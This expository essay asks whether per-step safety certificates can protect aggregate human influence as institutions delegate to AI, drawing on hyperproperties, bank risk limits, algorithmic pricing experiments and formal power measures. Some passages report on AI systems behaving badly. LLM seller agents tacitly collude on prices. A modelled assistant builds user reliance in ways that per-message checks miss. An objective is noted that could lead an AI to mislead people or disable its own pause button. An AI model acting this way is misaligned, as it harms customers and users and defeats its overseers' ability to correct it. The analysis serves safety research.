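With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. If an agency answers two questions, with bounds $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the factors multiply, so the pair of answers satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. Ten answers at 0.1 therefore use up a budget of 1. Losses of influence add in the same way once they are converted to logarithms. A 1% loss uses $\ln(1/0.99) \approx 0.01005$ of the influence budget, and a floor of 80% allows a total of $\ln(1/0.8) \approx 0.2231$, enough for 22 steps with a small remainder.

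The privacy theorem holds because the bound on each answer is a worst case. It is valid for every possible dataset, and even if somebody picks the second question after seeing the first answer. An influence budget would need the same kind of bound. Each step would have to reduce human influence by at most 1%, no matter what others have already handed over to AI.

### When the parts change each other's surroundings

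Such bounds are hard to get, because the harm done by one transfer can depend on the others. Suppose a tenant whose claim the office has wrongly denied can turn to a reviewing official, an ombudsman and a court. Each independently corrects such an error 80% of the time, so the chance that the error is corrected is $1 - 0.2^3 = 99.2\%$. Now each of the three institutions wants to hand its reviews to an AI that repeats the original calculation and never finds the error. If only one does this, the chance falls to 96%, a loss of about 3%. Each institution can therefore prove that its own step lowers the tenant's chance by less than 5% if the other two carry on as before, but if all three go ahead, the chance falls to zero.

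If the steps were taken one after another and a gate recalculated the loss each time, the losses would be 3%, 17% and 100%, so a 5% limit would stop the second step. The mistake is to check each step using information that the other steps have made out of date.

Engineers avoid this mistake with assume-guarantee reasoning. As Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) explain in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a verification theorem about an AI system shows that the system will meet its requirements as long as its environment satisfies certain assumptions. When two systems work side by side, each is part of the other's environment, so their guarantees combine if each system's guarantee is enough to satisfy the other's assumptions. To avoid circular reasoning, an engineer usually proves that each system will meet its guarantee at the next step as long as the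 other has met its own up to now. In the tenant's case, the ombudsman's proof assumes that the court still reviews errors, but the court has given no such guarantee.

Russell and colleagues hoped that even very large systems could have certain kinds of safety guarantee once researchers understand well how to extend guarantees from components to entire systems. That seems realistic for an aircraft, where one company knows all the parts and can require their assumptions to match. They also noted that an AI system often operates in surroundings its designer only partly knows.

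People are the least predictable part of an AI system's surroundings, and they adapt. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely. If human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that record no longer shows how safe the car is. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend assuming that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations simply because people use it. The world model they require of a car company would therefore have to include how drivers respond to competitors' cars, some of which don't exist yet.

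### Requirements that no single output can break

Influence depends on what would have happened if people had chosen differently, which a record of what did happen doesn't contain. A gate therefore can't measure influence from the present state of the world, although the budget requires it to.

Computer scientists call the state-by-state record of one run of a system a trace. A trace property divides runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a system has the property if all its possible runs are acceptable. In the 1980s Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every trace property combines a safety property, which rules out something bad, and a liveness property, which requires something good to happen eventually. "The office never pays more than the statute allows" is a safety property. A violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it, so a gate can catch it.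 "Every eligible tenant is eventually paid" is a liveness property. However long a tenant has waited, the payment may still come, which is one reason a gate that only blocks outputs can't enforce it.

Some requirements fit neither description. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a service whose average response time, over all its runs, must stay below one second. One slow run doesn't show whether the service meets this requirement, because that depends on how fast the others are. Another example is noninterference, which requires that on a computer that handles secrets, the actions of users with a high security clearance do not affect what other users see. Checking a run for noninterference means comparing it with the run in which the cleared users did nothing. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of a system's runs a hyperproperty.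 Formally, a trace property is a set of traces, and a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces.

Human influence is almost the reverse of noninterference, since it requires that what one group of people does makes a difference to the result. Suppose the statute lets the housing ministry set the cap on benefits each year at €200, €250 or €300, after consulting tenants. Here are two possible ministries:

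| | Tenants ask for a higher cap | Tenants ask for no change |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry that listens | €300 | €250 |
| Ministry that doesn't | €250 | €250 |

In a year when tenants ask for no change, both ministries set the cap at €250 and can produce the same valid certificate that it is lawful. A cap of €250 in a year when tenants asked for more doesn't prove that the ministry ignored them, because their letters may have persuaded it to drop a plan to cut the cap to €200.

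Let $T$ be the set of a system's possible runs, $c(t)$ what people choose in run $t$, and $o(t)$ the outcome. In its simplest form, "the outcome depends on what people choose" means that

$$\exists\, t, t' \in T: \quad c(t) \neq c(t') \ \text{ and } \ o(t) \neq o(t'),$$

where the two runs are alike in everything else that people outside the system feed into it. Whatever single run somebody observes, there is a possible system that includes this run and also meets the condition, because it would have acted differently if people had chosen differently. So no single output can break the condition. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) makes the general point that nobody can decide whether a system has a hyperproperty by looking at its traces in isolation.

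Delegation can destroy such a property even if every resulting action was already allowed. Programmers often start with a design that leaves some choices open and settle them later. This is safe for trace properties, because every run of the narrower system was already a possible run of the wider one. Clarkson and Schneider show that it isn't safe for hyperproperties. In their example, a program may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so the set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is. If a programmer narrows the design so that the program always outputs the secret bit, every run is still one that the original design allowed, but anybody can now read the secret. An AI that sets the cap at €250 every year narrows the ministry's choices in the same way. The ministry could lawfully have chosen €250 in any of those years, so every certificate is valid, but the tenants' letters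 no longer affect the cap.

A verifier with a full model of the ministry's AI could still detect this. It could run the AI twice on the same file, with two different results of the consultation, and compare the caps. Clarkson and Schneider turned this idea into a theorem. If at most $k$ runs are enough to expose any violation of a hyperproperty, checking it for a system $S$ amounts to checking an ordinary safety property of $k$ copies of $S$ running side by side. A strict rule that different requests must always lead to different caps would need two copies, but few people would want such a rule, since one extra letter shouldn't move the cap. The weaker condition above only requires the verifier to find one pair of runs that differ in the right way. Logicians have also developed languages for writing such requirements, including HyperLTL, which lets a specification refer to several runs at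 once. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) describes HyperLTL as a significant step towards a general logic for hyperproperties.

The limit therefore applies to gates that inspect one output at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition of guaranteed safe AI isn't restricted in this way, because their specification rates a whole policy in a world model and so could rate how the policy responds to different choices. But such a check has to examine how the AI arrives at its outputs, and proof gates were appealing because they let people ignore that. The check also works only for something a verifier can rerun, such as a ministry's software. Nobody can rerun last year's election with a different result, so any check on a whole country has to rely on a model of the country.

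### Banks that are each within their limit

Financial regulators have run into the same problem in practice. Banks limit their risk using Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, say on one day in a hundred. A common rule is that a bank's VaR may not be higher than its capital, the part of its assets that it doesn't owe to anyone. This rule is a specification for one bank, and the bank's statistical model of price movements serves as the world model.

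The rule can make a fall in prices worse. A bank with €100 million in assets, €95 million in debt and therefore €5 million in capital is exactly at its limit if its VaR is 5% of its assets. If prices fall by 1%, its assets are worth €99 million and its capital drops to €4 million. With that capital it can hold only €80 million in assets, so it has to sell €19 million worth and repay debt with the money. If many banks do this at once, prices fall again. A further 1% drop reduces the bank's capital to €3.2 million and forces it to sell another €15.2 million. After each round of sales the bank is back within its limit. Greater price swings will also raise the VaR its risk model estimates, so it has to sell even more.

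*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) models this loop mathematically. Its financial institutions maximise profit and don't mind risk, but they have to keep their VaR within their capital. They trade with ordinary investors who buy more when prices are low. The model leaves out every other channel, so any amplification must come from the VaR limit. It can be solved exactly, which gives the volatility of prices for any amount of capital in the financial sector. Without institutions, news alone would produce a volatility of 40% a year. Institutions with plenty of capital bring it below 40%, because they absorb shocks. As their capital shrinks, volatility rises steeply above 40%, because they have to sell when prices fall. A simulation lasting a year and a half compared markets with and without such institutions, using the same news for both. Prices rose much further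 and then crashed harder in the market with institutions.

They call it a fallacy of composition to think that the system is safe if every institution is. They compare the system to the Millennium Bridge in London. When the bridge swayed a little, pedestrians adjusted their stance, which pushed it further in the same direction, and soon they were all moving in step. *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2004) had earlier simulated markets with and without such regulation. Prices were lower and more volatile with it, especially in a crisis.

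The problem arises because each bank's risk model assumes that prices move for reasons unrelated to the bank and its competitors. Danielsson and colleagues consider this assumption fairly harmless on perhaps 99.9% of trading days, when banks differ in what they buy and sell. On the remaining days, the banks sell the same assets together, and the assumption is false because they are all relying on it.

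These results come from models and simulated prices. Danielsson and colleagues do not estimate how much VaR limits contributed to any real crash, although they point out that the usual explanation of the October 1987 stock market crash involves a similar loop among investors who sold automatically as prices fell. Limits on single banks can still be useful. According to *What happens when you regulate risk?* (Zigrand and Danielsson, 2001), they make one form of systemic crisis less likely, but they also make markets more volatile and falls steeper.

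### Sellers that never agree on a price

The benefits office takes the tenant's rent of €600 as given, but pricing software may have set it. The US Department of Justice has sued RealPage, whose pricing software many landlords use, alleging that the company let them share confidential information and align their rents. If the allegation is true, the software served as a channel between the landlords. Economists have also found that some pricing algorithms keep prices high without such a channel.

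The experiment that made this widely known is by now history. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two simulated sellers compete over and over again. Each used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and updates it by trial and error. The programs could choose among 15 prices, knew the prices of the previous round and couldn't communicate. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured the result with

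$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the sellers' average profit, $\pi^N$ the profit under normal competition and $\pi^M$ the profit if they acted as a monopoly. A value of 0 means competition and a value of 1 means a perfect cartel. The programs reached between 0.7 and 0.9. If one of them undercut the other, the other cut its price as well for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high level. Nobody had programmed them to do this. The main weakness of the experiment as a warning was its pace, since in a typical setting the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down.

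Language models are much faster. In an experiment by Sara Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 agents instructed to maximise long-run profit reached high prices within 300 rounds. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and told some seller agents to maximise profit over a long horizon ("patient") and others over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
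|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that the high prices are fragile and that antitrust authorities should encourage a variety of algorithms. An experiment from October 2026 complicates this. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) set up markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four vendors with as little reasoning as the settings allowed, and tested eleven combinations of models in 20 runs of 200 rounds each. The prompts didn't mention competitors' strategies or coordination. On the same $\Delta$, markets with four Claude sellers reached 79%, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets made no extra profit, but only because their prices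 drifted above what a monopoly would charge. Overall, mixed markets were not significantly more competitive than uniform ones. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were worse for customers than the uniform markets of the models in them, and only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly better than the average uniform one.

The way a company sets up the model matters too. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents could keep prices high when they faced each other if they set one price per round and saw a full history of their rivals' prices. Agents that occasionally adjusted a range of prices, using a summary of their own profits, moved towards competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to look at more than the model and its prompt.

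In all these experiments, a certificate that a seller had exchanged no messages with its rivals would have been valid, but customers would still have paid too much. Such a certificate covers most of what the law forbids, because in the United States and many other countries collusion is illegal only if the sellers communicate.

### A local test that does add up

For prices, researchers have also found a condition on single sellers that protects the whole market. It is based on regret, the profit a seller has missed. Suppose a shop charged €8 in some weeks and €10 in others. Its best-in-hindsight regret is how much more it would have earned by charging the best single price every week. Its calibrated regret is how much more it would have earned by replacing each price with a better one, say €7 whenever it charged €8 and €9 whenever it charged €10. A shop with low calibrated regret is responding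 to the market about as well as it can, so it isn't passing up sales to keep prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) summarises earlier work by Hartline, Long and Zhang and by Chassang and Ortner, which shows that prices are competitive if every seller has low calibrated regret.

Even if every seller passes the weaker test, the market may not be competitive. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a market with two sellers in which one manipulates the other into keeping prices high for a constant share of the rounds. Both earn more than they would under competition, but the best-in-hindsight regret of both shrinks towards zero. A regulator could apply either test to one seller at a time and prove that each passes, but only the calibrated test protects customers.

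Hartline and colleagues mention that a regulator could write a formal specification that excludes collusion and ban any pricing algorithm without a proof that it complies. They propose instead to audit sellers' data afterwards. The audit needs the seller's costs, and if the auditor knows only that they lie in a wide range, a seller with inflated prices can pass because its prices would be reasonable for a firm with higher costs. In simulations, Q-learning sellers that kept prices high failed the audit when the auditor had a narrow range of costs and passed when the range extended far above their true costs. A proof would probably have the same weakness.

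So local guarantees can protect an aggregate property if somebody has worked out which local guarantee is strong enough. Economists could do this for prices because they can calculate what a competitive market looks like. In Lee's experiment, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05, so it is easy to see where a run falls between them. Bank losses are just as easy to measure in euros. Human influence has no such scale, and researchers can't rerun a country's history 1,000 times to find out what usually happens.

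The comparisons have other limits. In the pricing experiments, competition among five sellers brought the price back almost to the competitive level, but competition is also one of the main reasons organisations delegate to AI. A crash is obvious within days, and banks can raise new capital afterwards. A loss of influence could go unnoticed for years while services improve, and the people who might have reversed it may have left by then. Neither case is evidence that people are losing influence, but both make it harder to assume that influence is safe because every output is safe. Enforcing a budget with a floor of 80% would also require a way to tell a step that reduces influence by 1% from one that reduces it by 10%.

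## Writing human influence as a formal property

Setting an influence budget requires a definition of influence that a checker can use. Some proposed definitions count decisions or votes, and others come from information theory and from work on robots that assist people. Instead of measuring influence on a scale, other researchers list things an AI must never do.

Three invented cases from the world of housing benefit help to compare them:

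- A tenant lets an AI file her claims. She is glad to be rid of the paperwork, looks at the result now and then, and would take the job back if it went badly. A good measure should show little or no loss.
- An official has to sign every award, and he signs whatever the AI proposes. The rules give him the last word, but his judgement no longer affects anything, so a good measure should show an almost total loss.
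- Tenants have spent years talking to the ministry's AI assistant, and they now want whatever the ministry was planning to do anyway. The ministry would still act on their letters if they asked for something else. Most people would call this a loss of influence too.

### Counting decisions

The simplest measure is the share of decisions that people make. The tenant's share falls from 100% to zero when she hands over her paperwork, and the official's stays at 100%, so the measure is wrong in both cases. The measure also depends on what counts as one decision. An AI that sets next year's cap makes one decision but changes more awards than an AI that decides a thousand claims.

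Counting the decisions that people can reverse measures influence better for the tenant, who can reverse all of hers, than for the official, who has the formal power to reverse all of his but never does.

Information theory offers a way to look at what he actually contributes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses it to estimate a person's share of responsibility in a system that combines people and machines. A simple measure in the same spirit asks how uncertain the decision $Z$ still is once the AI's proposal $A$ is known:

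$$R = \frac{H(Z \mid A)}{H(Z)}$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits. For the official who signs everything, $R$ is 0, as it should be. If the AI proposes payment for half of the claims and the official overrules it in one case in ten, $R$ is 0.47. But an official who ignores the file and tosses a coin gets 1, the highest possible score. An official who studies every file and agrees with the AI each time gets 0, the same as the one who signs without reading. These two would act differently only if the AI made a mistake, so if it made none for a year, nobody could tell from that year's record which official was which.

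### Voting power

Political scientists measure a person's influence on a collective decision by the probability that their vote is decisive. Lionel Penrose proposed this measure in 1946, and John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in the 1960s. The calculation treats each vote as an independent coin toss. In a committee of five under majority rule, a member's vote is decisive if the other four split two to two. That happens in 6 of the 16 ways they can vote, so each member has a 0.375 probability of being decisive.

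If two members always follow the same AI adviser, each of the other three casts the deciding vote only when both of her independent colleagues vote against the two followers, which has a probability of 0.25. The adviser has no seat, but it decides the outcome unless all three independent members agree, so its probability of being decisive is 0.75. If a third member also follows the adviser, it always decides the outcome.

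| Members who follow the adviser | Each independent member | The adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

The committee's rules have not changed. The independent members lose power because the other two now vote together, not because those two take advice from an AI. If the two had used unrelated advisers, the other three would have kept their voting power of 0.375. This matters for a country where many institutions take advice from the same few models.

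Another common measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, is the fraction of all possible voting orders in which a given voter completes the majority. The voters' shares add up to 1, so the transfer of influence to the adviser is easy to follow. Each of the five members starts with a fifth. When two of them follow the adviser, the adviser has a half and each of the three independent members has a sixth.

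Researchers have adapted such indices to settings where people influence one another. *The Spread of Voting Attitudes in Social Networks* (2018) uses the Shapley–Shubik index to model how attitudes spread through a network. *Satisfaction in societies with opinion leaders and mediators* (2014) describes groups of leaders, followers and independents. In one version, followers drop their own view only if all their leaders take the opposite one. According to *Measuring satisfaction in societies with opinion leaders and mediators* (2016), every power index for ordinary voting can be carried over to such models.

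To use any of them, an observer needs to know who follows whom, because a calculation from the committee's rules alone would still give each member a voting power of 0.375. Decisiveness also ignores what the vote is about. If the AI drafts the options and the committee can choose only between a cap of €249 and one of €250, each member has the same voting power as before but hardly any influence on housing policy.

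### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a more general measure in 2005, which they called empowerment. They treated a person's actions as signals and the later state of the world as the message that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, in bits:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

The mutual information $I(A;S')$ is how much knowing the action $A$ reduces uncertainty about the next state $S'$, starting from state $s$. The capacity is the maximum of $I(A;S')$ over all ways of choosing actions. A person with four actions that lead to four different results has a capacity of 2 bits. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that the capacity is zero if every action leads to the same state.

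Empowerment captures a difference that a gate cannot detect from a single output. The two ministries could certify the same €250 cap, but tenants have one bit of empowerment under the ministry that listens to them and none under the other. However, *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, explains that it covers only potential influence. The official who signs everything still has his full bit because he could refuse.

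Empowerment can also be high when people have no use for the options they have. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can help a person with one of four goals in two ways. It can give her a board with seven switches unrelated to any of the goals, or it can freeze the board and let her reach whichever goal she likes. Over three steps, she can use the board in $8^3 = 512$ ways, since at each step she can flip one of the seven switches or none, and this gives 9 bits of empowerment. If she can reach her goal instead, only 13 histories are possible, because she reaches one of the four goals at one of the three steps or never does, and this gives 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment would therefore give her the board. An office could similarly raise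 people's empowerment by filling its claims portal with settings they have no use for.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. It is zero for the useless switches, but it can be high even when people don't get what they want. Suppose a third ministry asks tenants whether they would prefer a higher cap or a higher income limit, and always does the opposite. Anybody who knew this could work out the tenants' wishes from the result. In the paper's numerical example, one interface gives people what they want 90% of the time and a scrambled one never does, but both score 0.9 bits.

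Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that revelation can never exceed empowerment, and that people's ability to reach their goals sets a minimum for revelation. Neither theorem works in reverse, so only a measure of whether people can reach their goals supports a guarantee. In 1,000 random environments without useless switches or scrambled results, empowerment and revelation picked the same best state only 57.8% of the time. Revelation and its goal-based minimum agreed 41.8% of the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not recommend any of these measures as a safe objective on its own.

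### Power as the ability to reach goals

The measure of goal attainment they build on comes from Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. A goal here is a set of possible states of the world, such as all those in which the tenant lives in a bigger flat. For each goal $g$, $V(g)$ is the probability that she would reach it if she tried, given her knowledge, her mistakes and what others do, including the AI. Her power in bits is

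$$W = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(g)^{\zeta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably bring about, and Heitzig and Potham set it to 2 in their experiment. A person who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has $\log_2(1+1) = 1$ bit. A person who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes, can reach each with probability $\tfrac12$ and has $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac14) = 0$ bits.

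The AI does not need to know a person's actual goal, and Heitzig and Potham deliberately keep it from guessing. In a small simulated grid, a robot trained to raise a person's power fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way in all five training runs, although nobody had told it that the person wanted to get through. A robot maximising empowerment would offer as many options as possible, but their formula discourages useless ones because it accounts for people making more mistakes when they have more options. The best number of options is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta$ describes how reliably a person chooses. With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, that is about 19.

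This measure can account for the official who signs everything, because its model of human behaviour includes habit. Suppose he signs without thinking in 90% of cases and otherwise does what he wants. If the AI proposes a payment, he reaches the goal "pay" with certainty and the goal "refuse" with probability 0.1. His power is $\log_2(1 + 0.01) \approx 0.014$ bits, compared with 1 bit if he made up his own mind each time. This result depends on an accurate estimate of his habits, and Heitzig and Potham warn that flaws in training could produce a convenient but inaccurate world model. They mention the parameters for human behaviour in particular.

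The formula can assign a member of the committee of five more power when she has no vote. An independent member gets the outcome she votes for with a probability of $0.5 + 0.375/2 = 0.6875$. With two possible outcomes and $\zeta = 2$, her power is $\log_2(2 \times 0.6875^2) \approx -0.08$ bits. If somebody abolished the vote and fixed the outcome forever, one goal would have a probability of 1 and the other 0, and her power would rise to 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham note that a person with no influence scores 0 in a predictable world and less than 0 in a random one. In a national vote, where one person hardly affects the result, each voter's score would rise by almost a full bit if the outcome were fixed instead. An exponent closer to 1 removes the problem for the committee, but then the formula gives less weight to reliability. A metric that adds up individuals' power in this way is therefore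 a poor guide to what they can do together, and citizens hold most of their power collectively.

Another weakness is that the AI's help counts towards a person's power, so someone who can do everything with the AI and nothing without it scores very well. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as if it might one day start acting at random or against people's power. They also note that their objective could encourage the AI to give people false beliefs about one another if this led to better results overall, or to disable its own pause button if it considered itself very useful. They are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, because these effects occur only when total human power rises.

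### Reliance on advice

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, starts from a system that can only talk. A driver asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later she follows every turn and could not find the way alone. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the share of her behaviour that follows the advice in round $t$. It changes according to

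$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t),$$

where $\eta$ is how strongly a message builds reliance and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades without it.

Oberman defines her power as what she can guarantee for herself whatever the assistant says. For a set of wishes $u$, it is the value of a game in which she chooses her best plan $\pi$ and the assistant then chooses the worst possible messages $\sigma$:

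$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma} V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon).$$

Here $x$ is her current situation. The disempowerment index then compares what she could have attained at the start without any assistant with what she can expect now:

$$\mathrm{Dis}_t = V^{\text{alone}}_{u_0}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}\big[V_t\big].$$

Oberman shows that the index has three parts. The first is how far the advice has already steered the person receiving it into a worse situation, and the second is how much she could no longer secure if the advice turned against her. He subtracts the third, which is how much the advice helps, from the sum of the first two. A good assistant can therefore have an index of zero or below even if she depends on it completely.

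A numerical example shows why checking single messages is not enough. The assistant earns approval in each round. A message that builds reliance lowers its approval by 0.1 immediately but raises $\varepsilon$ by 1% of the remaining distance to 1, which increases its approval later. If each round counts for 95% as much as the one before and reliance never fades, the assistant's best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows it 47% of the time, and then stop. If somebody resets the relationship after 15 rounds, building reliance never gains the assistant more approval than it loses, but it does if the reset comes after 16. The usual safety check, that no message moves behaviour by more than the current $\varepsilon$, always passes because $\varepsilon$ itself grows.

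The proofs rest on several assumptions. A person who does not follow the advice acts as if she had not heard it, so the model leaves out people who use a recommendation to make a better plan of their own. The assistant can recommend anything she could have done without it. Her skills do not decline, although in reality the driver would forget the route. The index always refers to $u_0$, the wishes she had at the start. Oberman leaves changes in wishes to later work and describes the guarantee as "per-relationship, not systemic". If an institution set a limit on reliance, it would work only if the people there did not rely on the assistant.

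### A list of prohibitions

People may not need to measure influence if a list of forbidden acts is enough to keep them safe. David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed this in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, though he has since replaced most of that draft with his programme at ARIA. His "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" (deontic means concerning duties) is that people can find a set of understandable features of possible futures, each with a value of zero or less, such that keeping all the values close to zero is technically feasible and makes existential safety very probable. Each feature works like a penalty, so zero means that nobody has broken that rule.

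A list of duties is attractive because it only has to rule out the worst outcomes, so nobody has to write down everything people value. Dalrymple compares it to laws, which he thinks have reduced harm by setting increasingly formal limits. A commenter on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubted that any finite set of duties would ensure existential safety.

Kulveit and colleagues class gradual disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, so a sufficient list would have to prevent it. Davidad's draft includes a minimum of good things, such as everyone keeping access to enough resources for their previous standard of living. That would prevent absolute disempowerment but still allow relative disempowerment, in which people live well but no longer make any decisions.

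Dalrymple hoped to build the list largely on boundaries, an idea that Andrew Critch formalized in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. Critch divides the world into a living system's inside $V$, its actions $A$, its perceptions $P$ and the environment $E$. The boundary is intact if the environment affects the inside only through perceptions. He measures leaks, which he calls infiltration, as

$$\text{Infil} = \underset{t}{\mathrm{Agg}}\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \,\big|\, V_t, A_t, P_t\big),$$

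where Agg is an average or a maximum over time. A knife changes a person's inside without passing through her senses, so it counts as infiltration.

Some boundary crossings are harmless. Critch's example is two single-celled organisms that open up to exchange DNA, each following its own decision rule. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple mentions a surgeon removing a tumour with the patient's consent, an operation that a strict protector of boundaries would prevent. He hoped that "boundary protocols" could settle such cases, but did not yet know how to work out the mathematics.

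Gradual disempowerment, however, happens through consent. Suppose the tenant lets an AI file her claims, the office lets an AI decide them, the ombudsman lets an AI review them and the minister lets an AI draft the next statute. Each of them opens their own boundary by their own decision rule, so no step is a violation, even if the office agreed only because it would otherwise have lost its work to a faster office. Manipulation can also avoid counting as a violation. A message reaches the tenants through their eyes and ears, so it belongs to $P$, and infiltration stays at zero however much the message changes what they want.

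Dalrymple agreed in the same exchange that protecting boundaries would not be enough for safety. He aimed to forbid harm, disrespect for autonomy and, most ambitiously, the exclusion of people from cooperation. Of these, the ban on exclusion would come closest to protecting human influence. He suggested using boundaries to identify humans and then treating them as players in a cooperative game, but said he had not thought much about it. According to *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, which collects his statements, he also did not expect to load much ethics into this list of prohibitions.

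Another candidate would be a rule against delegation that people cannot undo. It would allow the tenant's arrangement and forbid a contract that could never end. But the benefits office could keep the legal right to cancel long after its last experienced official had retired, so the rule would also have to cover the practical ability to cancel, which would again require a measure.

The philosopher William D'Alessandro, commenting on the boundary proposals, pointed to an older debate about whether freedom means that nobody interferes with you or that nobody has the power to interfere with you at will. Boundaries correspond to the first view. Oberman's worst-case definition explicitly follows the second, in which a person who depends on a kind master is still not free.

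### The three cases compared

The choice between these ideas changes the verdict on each case:

| Measure | Tenant glad to delegate | Official who signs everything | Tenants with shaped wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions made | Total loss | No loss | No loss |
| Share of decisions people can reverse | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Voting power, if followers are known | Loss | Total loss | No loss |
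| Empowerment | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Heitzig and Potham's power | No loss, or a gain | Almost total loss, if the model includes his habit | No loss |
| Oberman's guaranteed value | Loss | Total loss | Not covered |
| Oberman's index | Gain, if the advice is good | No loss, if the advice is good | Not covered |
| Boundaries | No violation | No violation | No violation |

Heitzig and Potham's measure does best on the first two cases but fails on the committee. Oberman's guaranteed value counts the tenant's arrangement as a loss because it assumes the worst advice and does not account for her ability to take the job back.

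None of the measures detects the shaped wishes. Any measure of whether people get what they want depends on which wishes it counts, and each choice has a problem. If it uses their present wishes, an AI can improve the score by changing what people want. If it uses the wishes they had at the start, as Oberman does, a tenant who learns something and changes her mind is counted as losing influence whenever she acts on her new view. Heitzig and Potham avoid the choice by counting all possible goals, but then the score doesn't change when people stop pursuing most of them.

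A more promising condition might concern how the tenants' wishes came about, requiring that they not depend on what the ministry wants. This is noninterference, applied to the ministry's plans and the tenants' opinions. It would allow an assistant that explains the law the same way whatever the minister is planning. But taken literally, it would also forbid the minister from persuading anybody with a good argument, so somebody would have to write down which kinds of persuasion are acceptable.

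### Who may write the specification

Even technical details of these formulas involve political decisions. Whoever lists the goals decides what counts as influence. If the list covers only private matters, such as where the tenant lives and when her money arrives, an AI that takes over housing policy and runs it efficiently will increase her measured power. If the list includes changing the statute, her measured power may not increase.

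Another decision is how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. Apart from a further adjustment for how power is spread over time, Heitzig and Potham score a society by $-\sum_h X_h^{-\xi}$, where $X_h$ is roughly the number of goals that person $h$ can reach. Suppose two people have two options each. With $\xi = 1$, the score is $-1$. If one of them loses an option, her term alone becomes $-1$, so no number of extra options for the other person can bring the total back to $-1$. With $\xi = 0.5$, the score starts at about $-1.414$, and the same loss raises the total if the other person's options increase to six or more. Heitzig and Potham choose $\xi = 1$ to protect a person's last choice. Many people would agree, but this is a choice about justice, and a proof that the AI maximises the formula would not show that the chosen value of $\xi$ is right.

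Davidad's draft had a procedure for such questions. AI services would help people express their wishes in the formal language of the world model. A "bargaining solver" would then calculate how each policy affects each stakeholder and choose one where no stakeholder could be made better off without making another worse off. The stakeholders would review the result and decide, perhaps by weighted majority vote, whether to deploy it.

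Bargaining tends to reproduce people's existing power. In the best-known solution, by John Nash, each side receives what it would get without an agreement, plus a share of the gains. Suppose tenants and the ministry divide 100 units, and each would get 30 without an agreement. They split the remaining 40 equally, so each gets 50. If tenants lose the officials who used to strike and protest on their behalf, and would now get only 10 without an agreement, they receive 40 and the ministry 60. A gate could certify both results as correct solutions. A specification written after people have lost bargaining power would therefore lock in part of the loss.

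The same problem arises in drafting if an AI turns people's wishes into formal statements and they approve what they cannot read, like the official who signs everything. In the discussion of his draft, Dalrymple warned that reading a language model's explanation cannot replace understanding the formal text. He placed his hopes in compact definitions and the kind of careful review large software companies use, where several people check each line.

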